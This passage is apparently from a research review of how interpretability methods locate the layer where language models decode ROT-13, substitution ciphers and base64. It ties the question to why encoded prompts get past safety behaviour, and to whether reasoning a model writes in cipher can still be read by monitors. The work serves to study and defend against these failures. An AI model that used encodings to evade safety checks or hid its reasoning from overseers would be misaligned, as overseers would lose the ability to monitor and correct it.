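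Centring doesn't correct for what Belrose and colleagues call "rogue dimensions", a few entries in the vector that vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of later layers. Subtracting the average leaves that variation in place, so it's safer to also divide each entry by its standard deviation, or to leave out the entries that vary most.

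A similarity of 0.3 between an encoded sentence and its plaintext is hard to interpret without a comparison. Researchers can compare each encoded sentence with the plaintexts of other sentences as well, and count how often its own plaintext is the closest match. With 100 candidates, guessing would succeed 1% of the time. Even a high success rate may partly reflect sentence length or punctuation rather than meaning.

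### Why lenses tend to give later layers than probes

A lens shows content only once it is in a form close to output tokens. A linear probe can detect content along any direction that separates the examples, even one unrelated to the words the model might write, so it tends to succeed at an earlier layer.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens can miss information that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents. A past-tense sentence raised the reading of a tense probe by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. The model was evidently tracking tense, since it continued such passages correctly in a related test. They also split the vectors for various concepts into a part that the lens could express in a few tokens and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance.

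In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) also argues that high probe accuracy is often too easy to achieve, particularly on simple classification tasks with long vectors, and that a poor logit-lens score doesn't show that the answer is missing from the layer.

A probe's success is also weak evidence that the model uses the content. As Barez and colleagues point out, a vector can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Lens readings have the same limitation, though it is less severe if the word also appears in the output. To test for use, researchers have to change the content and see whether the output changes to match. When Sonnet 4.5 was about to name soccer as the sport it had thought of, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "Soccer" component of its vectors with the "Rugby" one, and the model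 named rugby.

Because of these biases, a researcher who used only the logit lens would tend to find a late decoding depth, which favours the late-formation hypothesis, while one who used only a probe would tend to find an early depth, which counts against it. The layers that detect harm may not need the content in the form of output tokens, so there's no reason to treat the logit lens result as the true depth. Reporting both results seems better. If a transferred probe succeeds from layer 9 and the logit lens from layer 20, the model probably has the content in some form by layer 9, but neither method shows when later layers could first use it.

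### Which position to read

Every method reads one vector at a time, so researchers also have to choose a token position. Reading the vector at each payload token can show where a whole word first becomes readable. If the tokeniser splits Y2F0 ("cat") into Y2 and F0, the vector at Y2 can't contain the decoded "t" at any layer, although the model may guess it from context. The model can't decode the whole word before F0.

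Searching every position also produces chance matches. If a vocabulary had 100,000 tokens and the top 20 at each position and layer were random, a given word would appear in one list out of 5,000. Looking for ten plaintext words across 40 positions and 32 layers means 12,800 checks, so a researcher who accepted any appearance would expect two or three matches by chance. Real lists are not random, and common words probably appear more often than they would in random lists.

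The last payload token is a natural place to use transferred probes and centred cosine similarity because the model has read the whole payload by then, but one vector has to summarise everything. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained a system to reconstruct ordinary text from its last token's vector at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. The system's score for matching individual words fell from about 0.60 for 8-token texts to about 0.36 for 64-token texts, while recovery of the general topic declined much less. A long payload may therefore seem only partly decoded at this token even if the model recovered each word at its own position.

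The last prompt token comes after any closing instructions and template, immediately before the reply. He et al. took their lens readings there. This position suits the logit lens and the tuned lens best because the next token belongs to the answer, not the ciphertext. But it can make decoding look later than it is. If the model recovers "cat" inside the payload at layer 12 and attention carries it to the end of the prompt at layer 18, a reading at the last prompt token gives 18. Researchers need to account for the position they choose when they compare the result with a safety depth measured at a different one.

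The instruction before the payload can matter as much as the position. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 the same past-tense passage after two different questions. The word "past" appeared in the Jacobian lens when the question was about when the events took place, but never when it was about what word came next. The depth at which a payload's meaning appears may likewise differ between "Decode this" and "Answer this", so the test prompt should match the prompt whose safety is being assessed.

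### The plaintext baseline

A decoding depth of layer 14 could be late or perfectly normal, depending on when the same method finds the same content in plaintext. The useful quantity is the delay:

delay = decoding depth for encoded text − depth for its plaintext

If the logit lens can't find "cat" in an ordinary English sentence until layer 18, then finding it at layer 18 in a cipher is not evidence of a delay. The plaintext baseline has to use a comparable position, such as the last token of the sentence, where attention has to bring the information from earlier positions, as it does for encoded text. A probe at the plaintext token "cat" would give a depth of about zero, because that token's vector identifies the word before the first layer runs.

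Zhao and colleagues provide a rough baseline for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. For each of six layers, they trained a small network to turn the last token's vector into a form that a second language model could expand into text. On 16-token extracts from Wikipedia, recovery was best around layers 10 to 15 of 32, a relative depth of about 0.3 to 0.5. At layer 10, the system recovered roughly half the tokens. Sentence structure was easiest to recover around layer 10 and named entities at layer 15, while the topic was about equally recoverable from layer 10 to layer 20.

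The second language model can fill gaps with plausible text, but it couldn't have produced these results by guessing alone. When Zhao and colleagues trained the system on vectors paired with unrelated texts, its performance collapsed.

They tested only every fifth layer, so the best layer could be a few layers away from those they found. They also looked for the layer where recovery is best, which may come later than the first layer to pass a threshold. Layers 10 to 15 are therefore a guide to where the content of ordinary sentences is easy to find in this model, and a researcher using a probe or a lens would need to measure a new baseline with that method.

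Baselines do not carry over between models either. With the same approach, the best layer was 9 in Llama-3.2-3B and 15 in Mistral-7B, but 26 in Gemma-7B, which has only 28 layers. If Gemma-7B decodes a text near its top layers, that might be no later than where it understands plain English.

Part of any delay may come from reassembling words that the tokeniser has split. A second baseline, plaintext with spaces between the letters (such as "c a t"), could help separate this from the delay caused by decoding, because it also splits words into many tokens but involves no cipher. If the spaced text becomes readable as late as the encoded sentence does, splitting alone could account for the delay.

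### Comparing the methods

| Method | Question it answers | Typical bias | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Is a plaintext word present in roughly the form of an output token? | Late; often unreadable in early layers | A check that depends on no fitting corpus |
| Tuned lens | What final output does this layer's vector predict? | Can skip to the answer; depends on the fitting corpus | Middle layers on ordinary text; on ciphertext, only if lenses fitted on different corpora agree |
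| Jacobian lens | Which words does this vector make the model more likely to produce, now or later? | Mostly noise in the first third of layers; depends on the fitting corpus | Content that differs from the next token |
| Concept probe | Does the vector point in the plaintext direction for a chosen concept? | Early; responds to related concepts | Following one known word or topic through the layers |
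| Transferred probe | Does a distinction learned on plaintext also separate encoded texts? | Early; a low score is ambiguous | Comparing layers over many labelled sentences |
| Centred cosine similarity | Is an encoded sentence closer to its own plaintext than to others? | Early; sensitive to length and format | A first scan of all layers without labels |

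## What has been read from Caesar, substitution and bijection ciphers

Researchers have applied these methods to only a few models working with ciphers, and the depths they found differ widely. In the most detailed study, Fang and Marks fine-tuned a model to reason in ROT-13. A concept probe gave its clearest reading a quarter of the way up that model's network, while the logit lens was clearest almost three-quarters of the way up.

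### A model that reasons in ROT-13

Fang and Marks asked whether a model's reasoning could still be read from its internal activity if the written reasoning became unreadable. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open model with 80 layers that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They collected its English responses to ordinary user prompts, converted the reasoning to ROT-13 and left the answers in English. They then fine-tuned the model on 85,500 of these examples, so that it takes a question in English, reasons in ROT-13 and answers in English.

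Fang and Marks tested the model on 50 questions that each require two intermediate facts. One asks for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, so the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California to answer Sacramento. It answered 72% of the questions correctly. They also converted its ROT-13 reasoning back into English and searched for the intermediate facts, allowing for small misspellings. They found the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%. The model could therefore work through a problem in ROT-13, although it sometimes misspelled words.

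The logit lens score for each word of the reasoning is the probability that the lens gives to the word's English translation while the model is writing the word. When the model is partway through "pncvgny", for example, its next output token is another piece of ciphertext, but the score is the probability of "capital". The average score over all the reasoning was highest around layer 58, a relative depth of 0.72.

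The concept probes used a direction for each person or state, computed by taking the vector for a short text that contained little except the name and subtracting the vectors for random words. The cosine similarity between this direction and the vectors in the encoded reasoning peaked where the reasoning mentioned the name in ROT-13. The margin over a random control was widest around layer 20, a relative depth of 0.25, and shrank slowly in later layers.

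### What the lens shows at layers 40 and 60

Fang and Marks published the lens's top tokens for one whole piece of reasoning, about the capital of the state where the US president in 1905 was born. The model reasoned from Theodore Roosevelt to New York and then to Albany. The table matches tokens to three phrases, but only approximately, because the published lists leave out repeated words.

| Plaintext of the reasoning | Layer 40 | Layer 60 |
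|---|---|---|
| where Theodore Roosevelt was born | where Mr t Ung ed pite inton ington velt Rough born | where TR Theodore ed ore Roosevelt TR was born |
| the capital of New York is Albany | state ost fist cities ization sorts … State aley State | capital capt ital city New NY Albany ork state Albany |
| the answer should be Albany | answer 应该 therefore eral self nt cou aml alo | answer ering should q be Albany |

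A reader can easily follow the argument at layer 60. At layer 40, many of the tokens are noise, and "Albany" never appears, although the model wrote it five times. But "Roosevelt", "New York", "capital" and "born" all appear near the right places, and the last row contains 应该, Chinese for "should". A score that counts only the English translation misses that token, so it probably understates how much of the meaning is present at layer 40.

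Some of the readable tokens aren't evidence of decoding. ROT-13 leaves digits unchanged, so the many appearances of "190" in both lists could come from the model's own text.

The lens also shows words that the model never wrote. "Rough" probably comes from the Rough Riders, Roosevelt's cavalry regiment. In another example, about the US secretary of state in 2009, the lens showed "Cond" the first two times the model wrote the year. The model named only Hillary Clinton in its reasoning, but Condoleezza Rice had held the post until that January. A researcher who didn't know the plaintext could easily mistake such an association for part of the message.

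This happened in Fang and Marks's automatic translation method. A small language model rewrote the lens's output as readable English, and a larger one graded the result from 0 to 10 for similarity to the real reasoning. The small model turned "Cond" into a statement that Rice was secretary of state in 2009. In the Sally Ride example, it added her year of birth, which appeared in neither the reasoning nor the lens's output.

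Translations from layer 58 still received much higher grades than those from layer 40. Averaging the lens over layers 54 to 62 barely helped, while discarding tokens with low lens scores helped a lot. The method recovered much of the reasoning without the key, though the grades partly reflect what the small model could guess.

### Why the two readings are 38 layers apart

A gap in this direction is expected, since a lens needs content in roughly the form of an output token and a probe does not. But 38 layers is a large gap, and other differences between the measurements probably contribute.

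Fang and Marks tested the probes on people and states, which stay relevant for a sentence or more, whereas the lens had to match each successive word, including words such as "so" and "which". In English as well as in ROT-13, a model may represent Sally Ride as the topic by layer 20 but need many more layers to determine whether the next word is "Ride" or "she".

The model also has to turn each English word into ciphertext before writing it, and signs of this appear near the lens's peak. The layer 60 tokens include a stray "q" after "need", "find" and "should", whose ROT-13 forms all end in q ("arrq", "svaq" and "fubhyq"). The layer 40 tokens include none. The English words seem to be clearest just before ciphertext begins to replace them. If so, layer 58 is roughly where the model starts to encode its output, which may be well after the meaning first formed.

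Both figures give the layer where a signal peaks, whereas a decoding depth is the first layer where it passes a threshold. "Roosevelt" is already the lens's top token at several positions in layer 40, so measuring by first appearance would give a depth of 40 or less for that word. The probe's margin was presumably also detectable before layer 20.

The study also has no plaintext baseline, because Fang and Marks assumed that an investigator would not have the original model. That assumption makes sense for their question, but it means the study can't measure how much the cipher delayed processing. If the same model also gave peaks near layers 20 and 58 when reasoning in English, the cipher would have caused no delay.

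### Writing in cipher is not the same as reading it

The late-formation hypothesis is about a model that receives an encoded prompt and has to work out what it means, for example by recovering "California" from "Pnyvsbeavn". Fang and Marks's model received its questions in English and wrote the cipher itself. Before it wrote "Pnyvsbeavn", it already had "California" from its own reasoning and only needed to encode it.

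The early probe reading looks more relevant to decoding because it shows the plaintext direction for a name where that name appears in ROT-13, but ordinary recall could also explain it. The question had already described Sally Ride in plain English, so the model could have identified her at those tokens and carried the result forward by attention, without decoding anything. When Llama 3 8B correctly answered the two-fact questions of Biran and colleagues, the intermediate name became readable at an average relative depth of 0.28, close to the 0.25 that Fang and Marks found in a much larger model. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that recall could produce a reading this early.

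The model did have to take in some ciphertext, since each ROT-13 token it wrote went back in at the first layer. But later positions could draw on the English content already in the vectors of earlier positions, so the 72% score doesn't prove that the model decoded its own text afresh. A cleaner test would encode a sentence that the rest of the prompt doesn't hint at, such as "My neighbour keeps three goats", and apply a probe for goats at the end of the payload.

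The training method may also have made the English unusually easy to find. Fang and Marks used low-rank fine-tuning, which keeps each original weight matrix W and adds a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here B has only 8 columns and A only 8 rows. If W is an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, the correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 67 million in W. Fang and Marks also left the unembedding matrix unchanged, so the logit lens used the same word directions as in the original model.

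The training examples were the original model's own responses with the letters changed. The model may have found it easiest to fit them by reasoning much as before and adding a conversion step near the end. Fang and Marks acknowledge that this could have preserved most of the original representations, and that a model that developed an encoding through reinforcement learning might use representations less aligned with English.

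ROT-13 is also a favourable case. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, 2026) found that even frontier models struggle to reason in lesser-known ciphers, although they reason accurately in ROT-13. Models reason better in ciphers that are more common in pretraining data, and further fine-tuning improves this ability only slowly. With a less familiar cipher, a model might need more layers to process the text, or it might produce no usable English at any layer. The ROT-13 readings provide little evidence about which would happen.

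### A word cipher learned from examples

A newly invented mapping avoids the problem of familiarity. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could learn one from examples alone. (This is a different Fang from the one in the ROT-13 study.) The cipher replaces whole tokens with other tokens. For example, if "great" became "window" and "kettle" became "river", "a great kettle" would read "a window river". The prompt gives labelled examples, such as Amazon reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a new review to label, but never states the key.

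The control condition hides the same tokens but uses a random replacement each time. "Great" might be "window" in one review and "paper" in the next, so there is no key to learn. Fang and colleagues swapped tokens only with others of similar frequency and, where possible, chose examples that contained the test review's hidden words. They measured learning as the difference in accuracy between the two conditions.

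With 20 examples and 60% of the vocabulary shuffled, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 64.7% of Amazon reviews correctly in the control and 72.3% with the consistent cipher. With 50 examples, the figures were 72.5% and 82.6%. Accuracy in the control was well above the 50% expected from guessing because many words were still readable. Across four models and four tasks, again with 20 examples, the consistent cipher gave higher accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons, although many of the gains were small. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than the 8B model in both conditions, but the gap between the conditions was similar.

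These gains show that the models used the consistency of the mapping, but not that they recovered the hidden words. If "great" always becomes "window", a model can learn that reviews containing "window" tend to be positive. This shortcut doesn't use the meaning of "great", and it fails in the control.

In HellaSwag, another of the tasks, a model chooses the best of four endings for a passage, so no hidden word goes with a particular answer. Qwen 2.5 7B still gained 9.5 percentage points, from 52.8% to 62.3%. But a consistent cipher preserves repetition. If a passage and its correct ending both mention a guitar, both contain the same substitute, and the model can match them without knowing what the word means.

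Fang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for more direct evidence. They chose 30 common nouns, verbs and adjectives, gave each a substitute, and put 15 reviews containing the original word into the prompt. They then read the vector one position before each hidden word and calculated

rank difference = rank(t) − rank(c(t))

where t is the original token and c(t) is its substitute. Rank 1 is the lens's top choice, so a positive value means that the lens prefers the substitute. Suppose the next word in plaintext would be "great". Early in the prompt, the lens might rank "great" 40th and "window" 900th, which gives −860. After many examples, it might rank "great" 300th and "window" 50th, which gives 250.

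The real values followed this pattern. With the consistent cipher, the difference went from negative to positive in the deeper layers as the model saw more substitutions, while the control showed no trend. Fang and colleagues call these trends promising but weak, and none of the other interpretability methods they tried succeeded.

The reading is taken one token before "window", so it cannot show the model decoding "window" back into "great". The lens reads the model's prediction of the next token, and a positive value means that the model expects the substitute where English would have "great". The model may have worked out that "great" fits and then applied the key, or it may have learned a new use for "window" directly, much as a reader learns slang.

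To measure decoding, a researcher would have to look for the meaning of "great" in the vector at "window" or at a later token. The logit lens is poorly suited to this because it shows the next word, but a concept probe or a transferred probe could test it. A token cipher might be easier to decode than a letter cipher, since the model doesn't need to assemble letters into words. But the model has to set aside the existing meaning of "window", whereas a fragment such as "qme" has little meaning to set aside.

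### ALICE

Two purpose-built networks show decipherment itself more clearly. Shen and Smith built ALICE, an 85-million-parameter network for solving substitution ciphers with an unknown key, and read it at each of its 12 layers. ALICE takes in one character per token and must output the plaintext character at every position.

The first method, early exit, is a logit lens for ALICE: it applies the network's final decoding step to an earlier layer. This step first averages the vectors at every position where a given cipher letter occurs, so every F in the ciphertext gets the same translation. The error rate fell from layer to layer. The lower layers predicted frequent letters, the middle layers refined these into common words, and only the deepest layers produced a coherent sentence.

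Shen and Smith also trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the plaintext. They compared the probe's output with the true text by counting the n-grams (runs of n characters) in each and taking the cosine similarity of the counts. For example, "TAC" and "CAT" have a 1-gram similarity of 1 because they contain the same letters, but a 2-gram similarity of 0 because they share no pair of adjacent letters in the same order.

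Similarity for single letters was high even in the early layers, while similarity for longer runs stayed low until the later ones. A probe could score well on single letters by producing them in typical English proportions, without putting any in the right place. Longer runs are better evidence of deciphering because they are hard to match without it. Both methods therefore suggest that most of ALICE's words form in its later layers.

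A chat model might decipher text earlier than ALICE does. Shen and Smith trained ALICE only to produce plaintext at its output, so training didn't reward it for finishing early. A chat model needs layers left after deciphering to use the meaning. ALICE's attention also runs in both directions, so its processing of the first letter of a message can draw on the last, which is impossible in a standard chat model. And ALICE has to infer an unknown key, whereas a chat model may have learned the ROT-13 key in pretraining.

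ALICE may be more useful as a guide to how many layers the task needs. Shen and Smith trained versions with 2 to 24 layers, and the deeper versions were also wider. Performance improved up to the 12-layer version, but the 24-layer one did no better after the same number of training steps. About a dozen layers were apparently enough to infer the key and decipher the text in a network that did nothing else. Twelve layers are 15% of an 80-layer model, or 38% of a 32-layer one, so a large model doesn't seem to need its upper layers for decoding if it has learned an equally efficient procedure.

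General-purpose language models seem not to have learned a method for solving substitution ciphers. Shen and Smith found that these models often invent text and decode two different cipher letters as the same letter. GPT-5.1 did little better than chance in tests by Bafna and colleagues.

### Lexinvariant language models

In an earlier experiment, *Lexinvariant Language Models* (Huang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) used a network closer in design to a chat model. The network was a 12-layer transformer with 150 million parameters, trained to predict the next character. Huang and colleagues gave each character a random vector that stayed the same within a sequence but changed between sequences, whereas an ordinary model uses the same learned vector for "a" every time. Their model therefore cannot distinguish "a big banana" from "e cop cekeke".

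The model can predict such text only by using the pattern of repetitions, which means that it treats every input as a cipher. In theory, the best prediction averages over all the possible keys π:

p′(next | text) = Σ p(π⁻¹(next) | π⁻¹(text)) × P(π | text)

Here π⁻¹ undoes the key, p is an ordinary language model, and P(π | text) is the probability of the key given the text so far. The sum runs over every key.

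A small example adapted from Huang and colleagues shows how further ciphertext can reveal the key. Suppose a language has only two sentences, "ababab" and "babbbb", and a cipher may have swapped the two letters. After the ciphertext "aba", both keys are possible. If the letters are unswapped, the sentence is "ababab" and the next letter is b. If they are swapped, the plaintext so far is "bab", the sentence is "babbbb", and the next ciphertext letter is a. The model can only give a and b equal probability. If the next letter is b, the swapped reading would be "baba", which begins neither sentence. The letters must therefore be unswapped, and the letter after b must be a.

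The trained network behaved in much this way. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, was far higher than an ordinary model's at the start of a 512-character sequence. By the end, it had fallen to 3.38, compared with 2.00 for the ordinary model.

Huang and colleagues recovered the key by training a small two-layer probe on the network's final layer to predict the plaintext character for each cipher character. They took a majority vote over a window of 100 characters. Across 1,000 sequences, the keys from the last window were 99.6% correct on average. The probe is unlikely to have solved the cipher itself, because it saw one position at a time and each character's starting vector was random. The information had to come from the network's processing of the surrounding text.

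This is strong evidence that a left-to-right transformer can infer a cipher key within its forward passes. It doesn't show at which layer this happens, because the probe read only the final layer. A delay in recovering cipher text compared with plaintext wouldn't mean much in this model anyway, because it processes English as just another cipher, with a new random vector for each letter. A chat model has fixed vectors and has learned a great deal about ordinary words, so it could recognise plain English immediately and still need many layers for a cipher.

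### A cipher taught to small chat models

Newer work studies instruction-tuned models reading an enciphered prompt, the situation the late-formation hypothesis describes. The cipher experiments in *How Alignment Routes* (April 2026) used prompts that taught a random letter substitution through examples and then presented a sentence written in it. They measured how far the vectors pointed along a direction that separates sensitive plaintext from matched ordinary plaintext, rather than looking for plaintext words. This measurement is similar to using a transferred probe.

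In Phi-4-mini, which has 32 layers, the enciphered sensitive prompts scored about the same as ordinary prompts at layer 13. Their scores rose above the ordinary level only at layers 24 to 29, a relative depth of about 0.75 to 0.91. A pilot with eight prompts on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, showed a similar pattern. The enciphered prompts scored slightly below the ordinary ones at layer 17, but their score had risen to 29% of the plaintext score by the last layer.

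Late decoding would produce this pattern, but *How Alignment Routes* leaves open whether the late rise is recovered meaning. The rise could also come from the model treating the prompt as a formal puzzle. The replies don't resolve this, because the models mostly tried to decode the text or solve it as a puzzle. That shows they recognised the kind of task, but not that they recovered the sentence.

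Models of this size are often poor at ciphers, and they can't rely on a memorised key for a random substitution. If Phi-4-mini never recovered the plaintext, layers 24 to 29 can't be where it decodes the text. The rise in its probe score doesn't prove that it recovered the plaintext, given the false readings that Zhang and colleagues found.

The low scores in the middle layers are also ambiguous, because those layers might already have held the content in a different direction. But the study looked for a rise in one fixed direction across many layers and found one only near the top, so these models seem unlikely to decode this cipher into the plaintext form early.

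The ordinary prompts in the comparison appear to have been plaintext, so they differed from the enciphered ones in format as well as content. Ordinary sentences in the same cipher would be a better control. If their scores also rose at layers 24 to 29, the rise would be a response to the cipher rather than to the meaning of the sentences.

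## What has been read from base64

There is much less evidence on base64 than on ciphers. The most direct evidence seems to be an informal experiment by Evan Maunder, which suggests that a model recovers the meaning of encoded text within its first few layers, although unrelated sentences produce much the same pattern. If models do recover the meaning that early, the late-formation hypothesis could hardly explain safety failures on base64.

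### One sentence in three forms

The experiment grew out of an observation that Ng (2026) describes in *LLM Neuroanatomy*. In late 2023, Ng encoded the question "What is the capital of France? Answer in Base64!" in Base64 and sent it to a chat model. The model didn't write out any reasoning first, and its reply decoded to "The capital of France is Paris."

The model couldn't have copied "France" from the question, because the word starts at a different offset in the reply and is therefore encoded differently. It appears within ZiBGcmFuY2U/ in the question and as RnJhbmNl in the reply. Unless the model had memorised the encoded answer, it had to identify France, recall the capital and encode "Paris" in a single forward pass, so decoding can't have taken every layer. This limit is loose, because decoding in an 80-layer model could finish at layer 10 or layer 50 and still leave layers for the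 other steps. The question is also such a common example that the model may have seen it in encoded form.

Ng guessed that the early layers translate any format into a common internal form, the middle layers reason in that form, and the late layers translate back. Maunder tested this idea after reading Ng's post. According to Ng's *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), Maunder gave a model the same sentence in English, Mandarin and base64 and computed the cosine similarity of their vectors at every layer. The vectors for the three versions converged rapidly in the first few layers, stayed almost identical through the middle layers and separated in the final layers.

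Ng reports no similarity values and doesn't name the model or give its number of layers. Readers therefore can't convert "the first few" layers into a relative depth or check that the model can decode base64.

### Unrelated sentences converge too

Ng's follow-up in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* gives a strong reason to doubt that Maunder's curves show decoding. It used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 64 layers, and four inputs: a sentence about photosynthesis and a line of verse about the moon and the tide, each in English and in Chinese. The raw similarity of all six pairs started between 0.4 and 0.6 and rose to nearly 1 by about layer 5, even for the English sentence about photosynthesis and the Chinese verse, which share neither language nor content.

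By this measure, any two sentences seem to converge in this model's first few layers, so Maunder's base64 sentence could have followed the same curve even if the model had decoded none of it.

Ng attributes the high values to a large component shared by all the vectors at a given layer. Subtracting each format's average vector would remove this component, but there is only one base64 sentence, so its vector is the base64 average and the subtraction leaves zero.

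A useful test needs at least two sentences with different content. Suppose E₁ is "My neighbour keeps three goats", E₂ is "The train leaves at noon", and B₁ and B₂ are their base64 forms. If s is the similarity at some layer, the margin in favour of shared content is

margin = ½ [s(B₁, E₁) + s(B₂, E₂)] − ½ [s(B₁, E₂) + s(B₂, E₁)]

If the matching pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the others 0.90, the margin is 0.05. If every pair has a similarity of 0.95, the margin is zero, and the high values provide no evidence about meaning. Maunder measured only a matching pair, so we can't calculate a margin from that experiment.

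### How small the margins can be

A larger study by Ng shows how little raw similarity can depend on content, even in languages that models read well. Ng's *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* (2026) used sentences on eight topics, such as cooking and law, in eight languages, which makes 64 sentences and 2,016 pairs. It did not include base64. The average similarities for Qwen3.5-27B were:

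| Pair of sentences | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same content, different languages | 0.902 |
| Different content, same language | 0.891 |
| Different content, different languages | 0.829 |

Sharing content raised similarity by only 0.011 more than sharing a language did. In the earlier test with four sentences, the difference was 0.038 (0.920 against 0.882). A base64 sentence that scored 0.83 against its English original would be no more similar to it than unrelated sentences in different languages are to each other.

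Ng labels these averages as centred, but they are almost certainly raw. Subtracting a common average from n vectors makes them sum to zero. If they are about equally long, the average cosine over all pairs must then be close to

−1 / (n − 1)

which is −0.016 for 64 sentences. The average over all of Ng's pairs is about 0.84.

The averages also obscure differences between layers, and Ng's layer-by-layer plots are better evidence for a shared representation. From about layer 10 to layer 45, after centring, sentences with the same content in different languages were more alike than sentences with different content in the same language. Outside that range, language mattered more. Three other models, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same broad pattern. Even for ordinary languages, though, content did not outweigh language until about layer 10, several layers after the raw similarities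 had converged.

### The case for early convergence

Better-controlled work supports the idea that models bring different kinds of input into a shared form. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model represents inputs with similar meanings close together in its middle layers, even when one is in Chinese and the other in English, or one is code and the other prose. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from the different senses.

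Wu and colleagues compared 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Because raw similarity is hard to interpret, they subtracted the average similarity of sentences that were not translations of each other. Translations were more similar than this baseline in all four models, most clearly in the middle layers.

They also applied the logit lens to Llama-3 as it read 1,000 Chinese passages. In the early layers, the lens could not pick out the next word in either language. Between layers 17 and 31, it gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word itself. Using English words to change the model's vectors also changed its output on other kinds of input in predictable ways, so later layers use the shared representation.

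The same saving of effort might apply to base64, since a model that converts the text once can then use what it has learned from ordinary language. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, an online discussion of the first post, Ng argued that the alternative, an entire parallel structure just for base64, seemed implausible. This is a reasonable argument for conversion, but it doesn't show how many layers the conversion takes.

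*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025), a study of scripts, adds a causal test. It took the vector at the end of a word such as "elephant" in one translation prompt and inserted it in place of the vector for "sun" in another. If the model then produces the word for elephant, the vector must have carried the concept in a form that later layers could use. The concept transferred similarly whether the original word was in its native script or in Roman letters. Researchers could run the same test on base64, without a lens or probe, by inserting the vector from the end of an encoded "elephant" one layer at a time.

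The other layer results from Saji and colleagues are less relevant because they concern how a model writes a script, and a model could read the same script in much earlier layers. When Llama-2 7B translated a word into Hindi, romanised fragments appeared in layers 20 to 29 before the Hindi script did.

Serbian may be the closest natural equivalent to an encoding. Millions of people can read it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and the relation between the two scripts is almost a substitution cipher. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses Serbian because a fixed mapping converts one script to the other without loss.

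To compare such sentences, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction called a feature, each f is its strength, b is a constant, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. If A and B are the sets of features active on two sentences, their Jaccard overlap is

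J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.73 between the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a Serbian sentence, compared with 0.50 between Serbian and Russian versions in the same script. If each sentence had 100 active features, the pairs would share about 84 and 67 of them, respectively. The overlap between the two alphabets hardly depended on how differently the tokeniser split them. This is encouraging for base64, where the splits are very different.

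In some work on scripts, formats move apart with depth instead of starting apart and then merging. *The Latin Substrate* compared 900 sentences in native and romanised script and found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity between the two versions fell with depth for both Hindi and Arabic. A probe could barely tell the scripts apart in the early layers but did so almost perfectly in later ones. This is surprising because the two versions enter the network as different tokens. The result may partly reflect the shared component in raw vectors, and it's another reason not to infer a decoding depth from the shape of one similarity curve.

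### Why a familiar script may be a poor guide

Pretraining data contains a lot of Chinese and Cyrillic text. Models can learn what the Chinese word for "cat" means from the sentences around it, as they do with the English word, and store that meaning in the vectors of its tokens. Reading the word may therefore need no decoding step. A word's base64 form depends on where the word falls in the three-byte groups that base64 encodes, so each form appears less often and the model has less chance to learn it as a word.

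It is unclear how much encoded prose models have seen. In the online discussion, Ng wrote that models had almost certainly never seen ordinary conversations in base64. The writer Gwern replied that they almost certainly had, because the web pages, files and mangled emails in training data contain base64 versions of all sorts of things, and Ng agreed. Even so, models must see only a tiny fraction as much conversation in base64 as in Chinese or Russian.

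Ng's test of code and mathematics in *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* suggests that less language-like formats may converge later. The test expressed 12 topics, such as kinetic energy and compound interest, as an English sentence, a short Python function and a LaTeX formula. In the first ten layers, format affected similarity more than topic did. After centring, different topics in the same format reached a similarity above 0.6, while the same topic in different formats was below −0.2. Same-topic similarity didn't catch up until about layer 25, and it was slightly higher from about layer 27 to layer 33.

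For natural languages in Qwen3.5-27B, content began to outweigh language at about layer 10. The comparison is loose, since the two tests may have used different models. The code test may also make convergence look easier than it is, because the Python and LaTeX versions often share variable names, such as m and v for kinetic energy. Base64 has no such overlap with its plaintext.

### Features that respond to base64

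In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer and found features for base64. A dictionary of 512 features contained one for base64, and a dictionary of 4,096 split it into three. One of the three responded to digits in base64 and made another digit less likely to follow, because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token.

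Another feature responded strongly to ICAg, the base64 encoding of three spaces. When the researchers decoded the examples that activated it, they found readable text every time, usually code. The feature therefore distinguished encoded text from encoded images or other data, which is closer to recognizing content than detecting the format is.

A network could detect that a base64 string encodes text without recovering any of the words, so detection alone isn't evidence of decoding. The bytes of plain English text all have values below 128, so the first character in each group of four base64 characters has a value below 32. That character is therefore always a capital letter or a lowercase letter from a to f, and the network could recognize the text by this pattern.

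More recent catalogues also contain features for the base64 format. Neuronpedia, a public database of model features, lists one at layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B that responds to long runs of base64-style characters, such as those in files that store cryptographic keys. Those files encode binary data, so the feature can't depend on the meaning of decoded English text.

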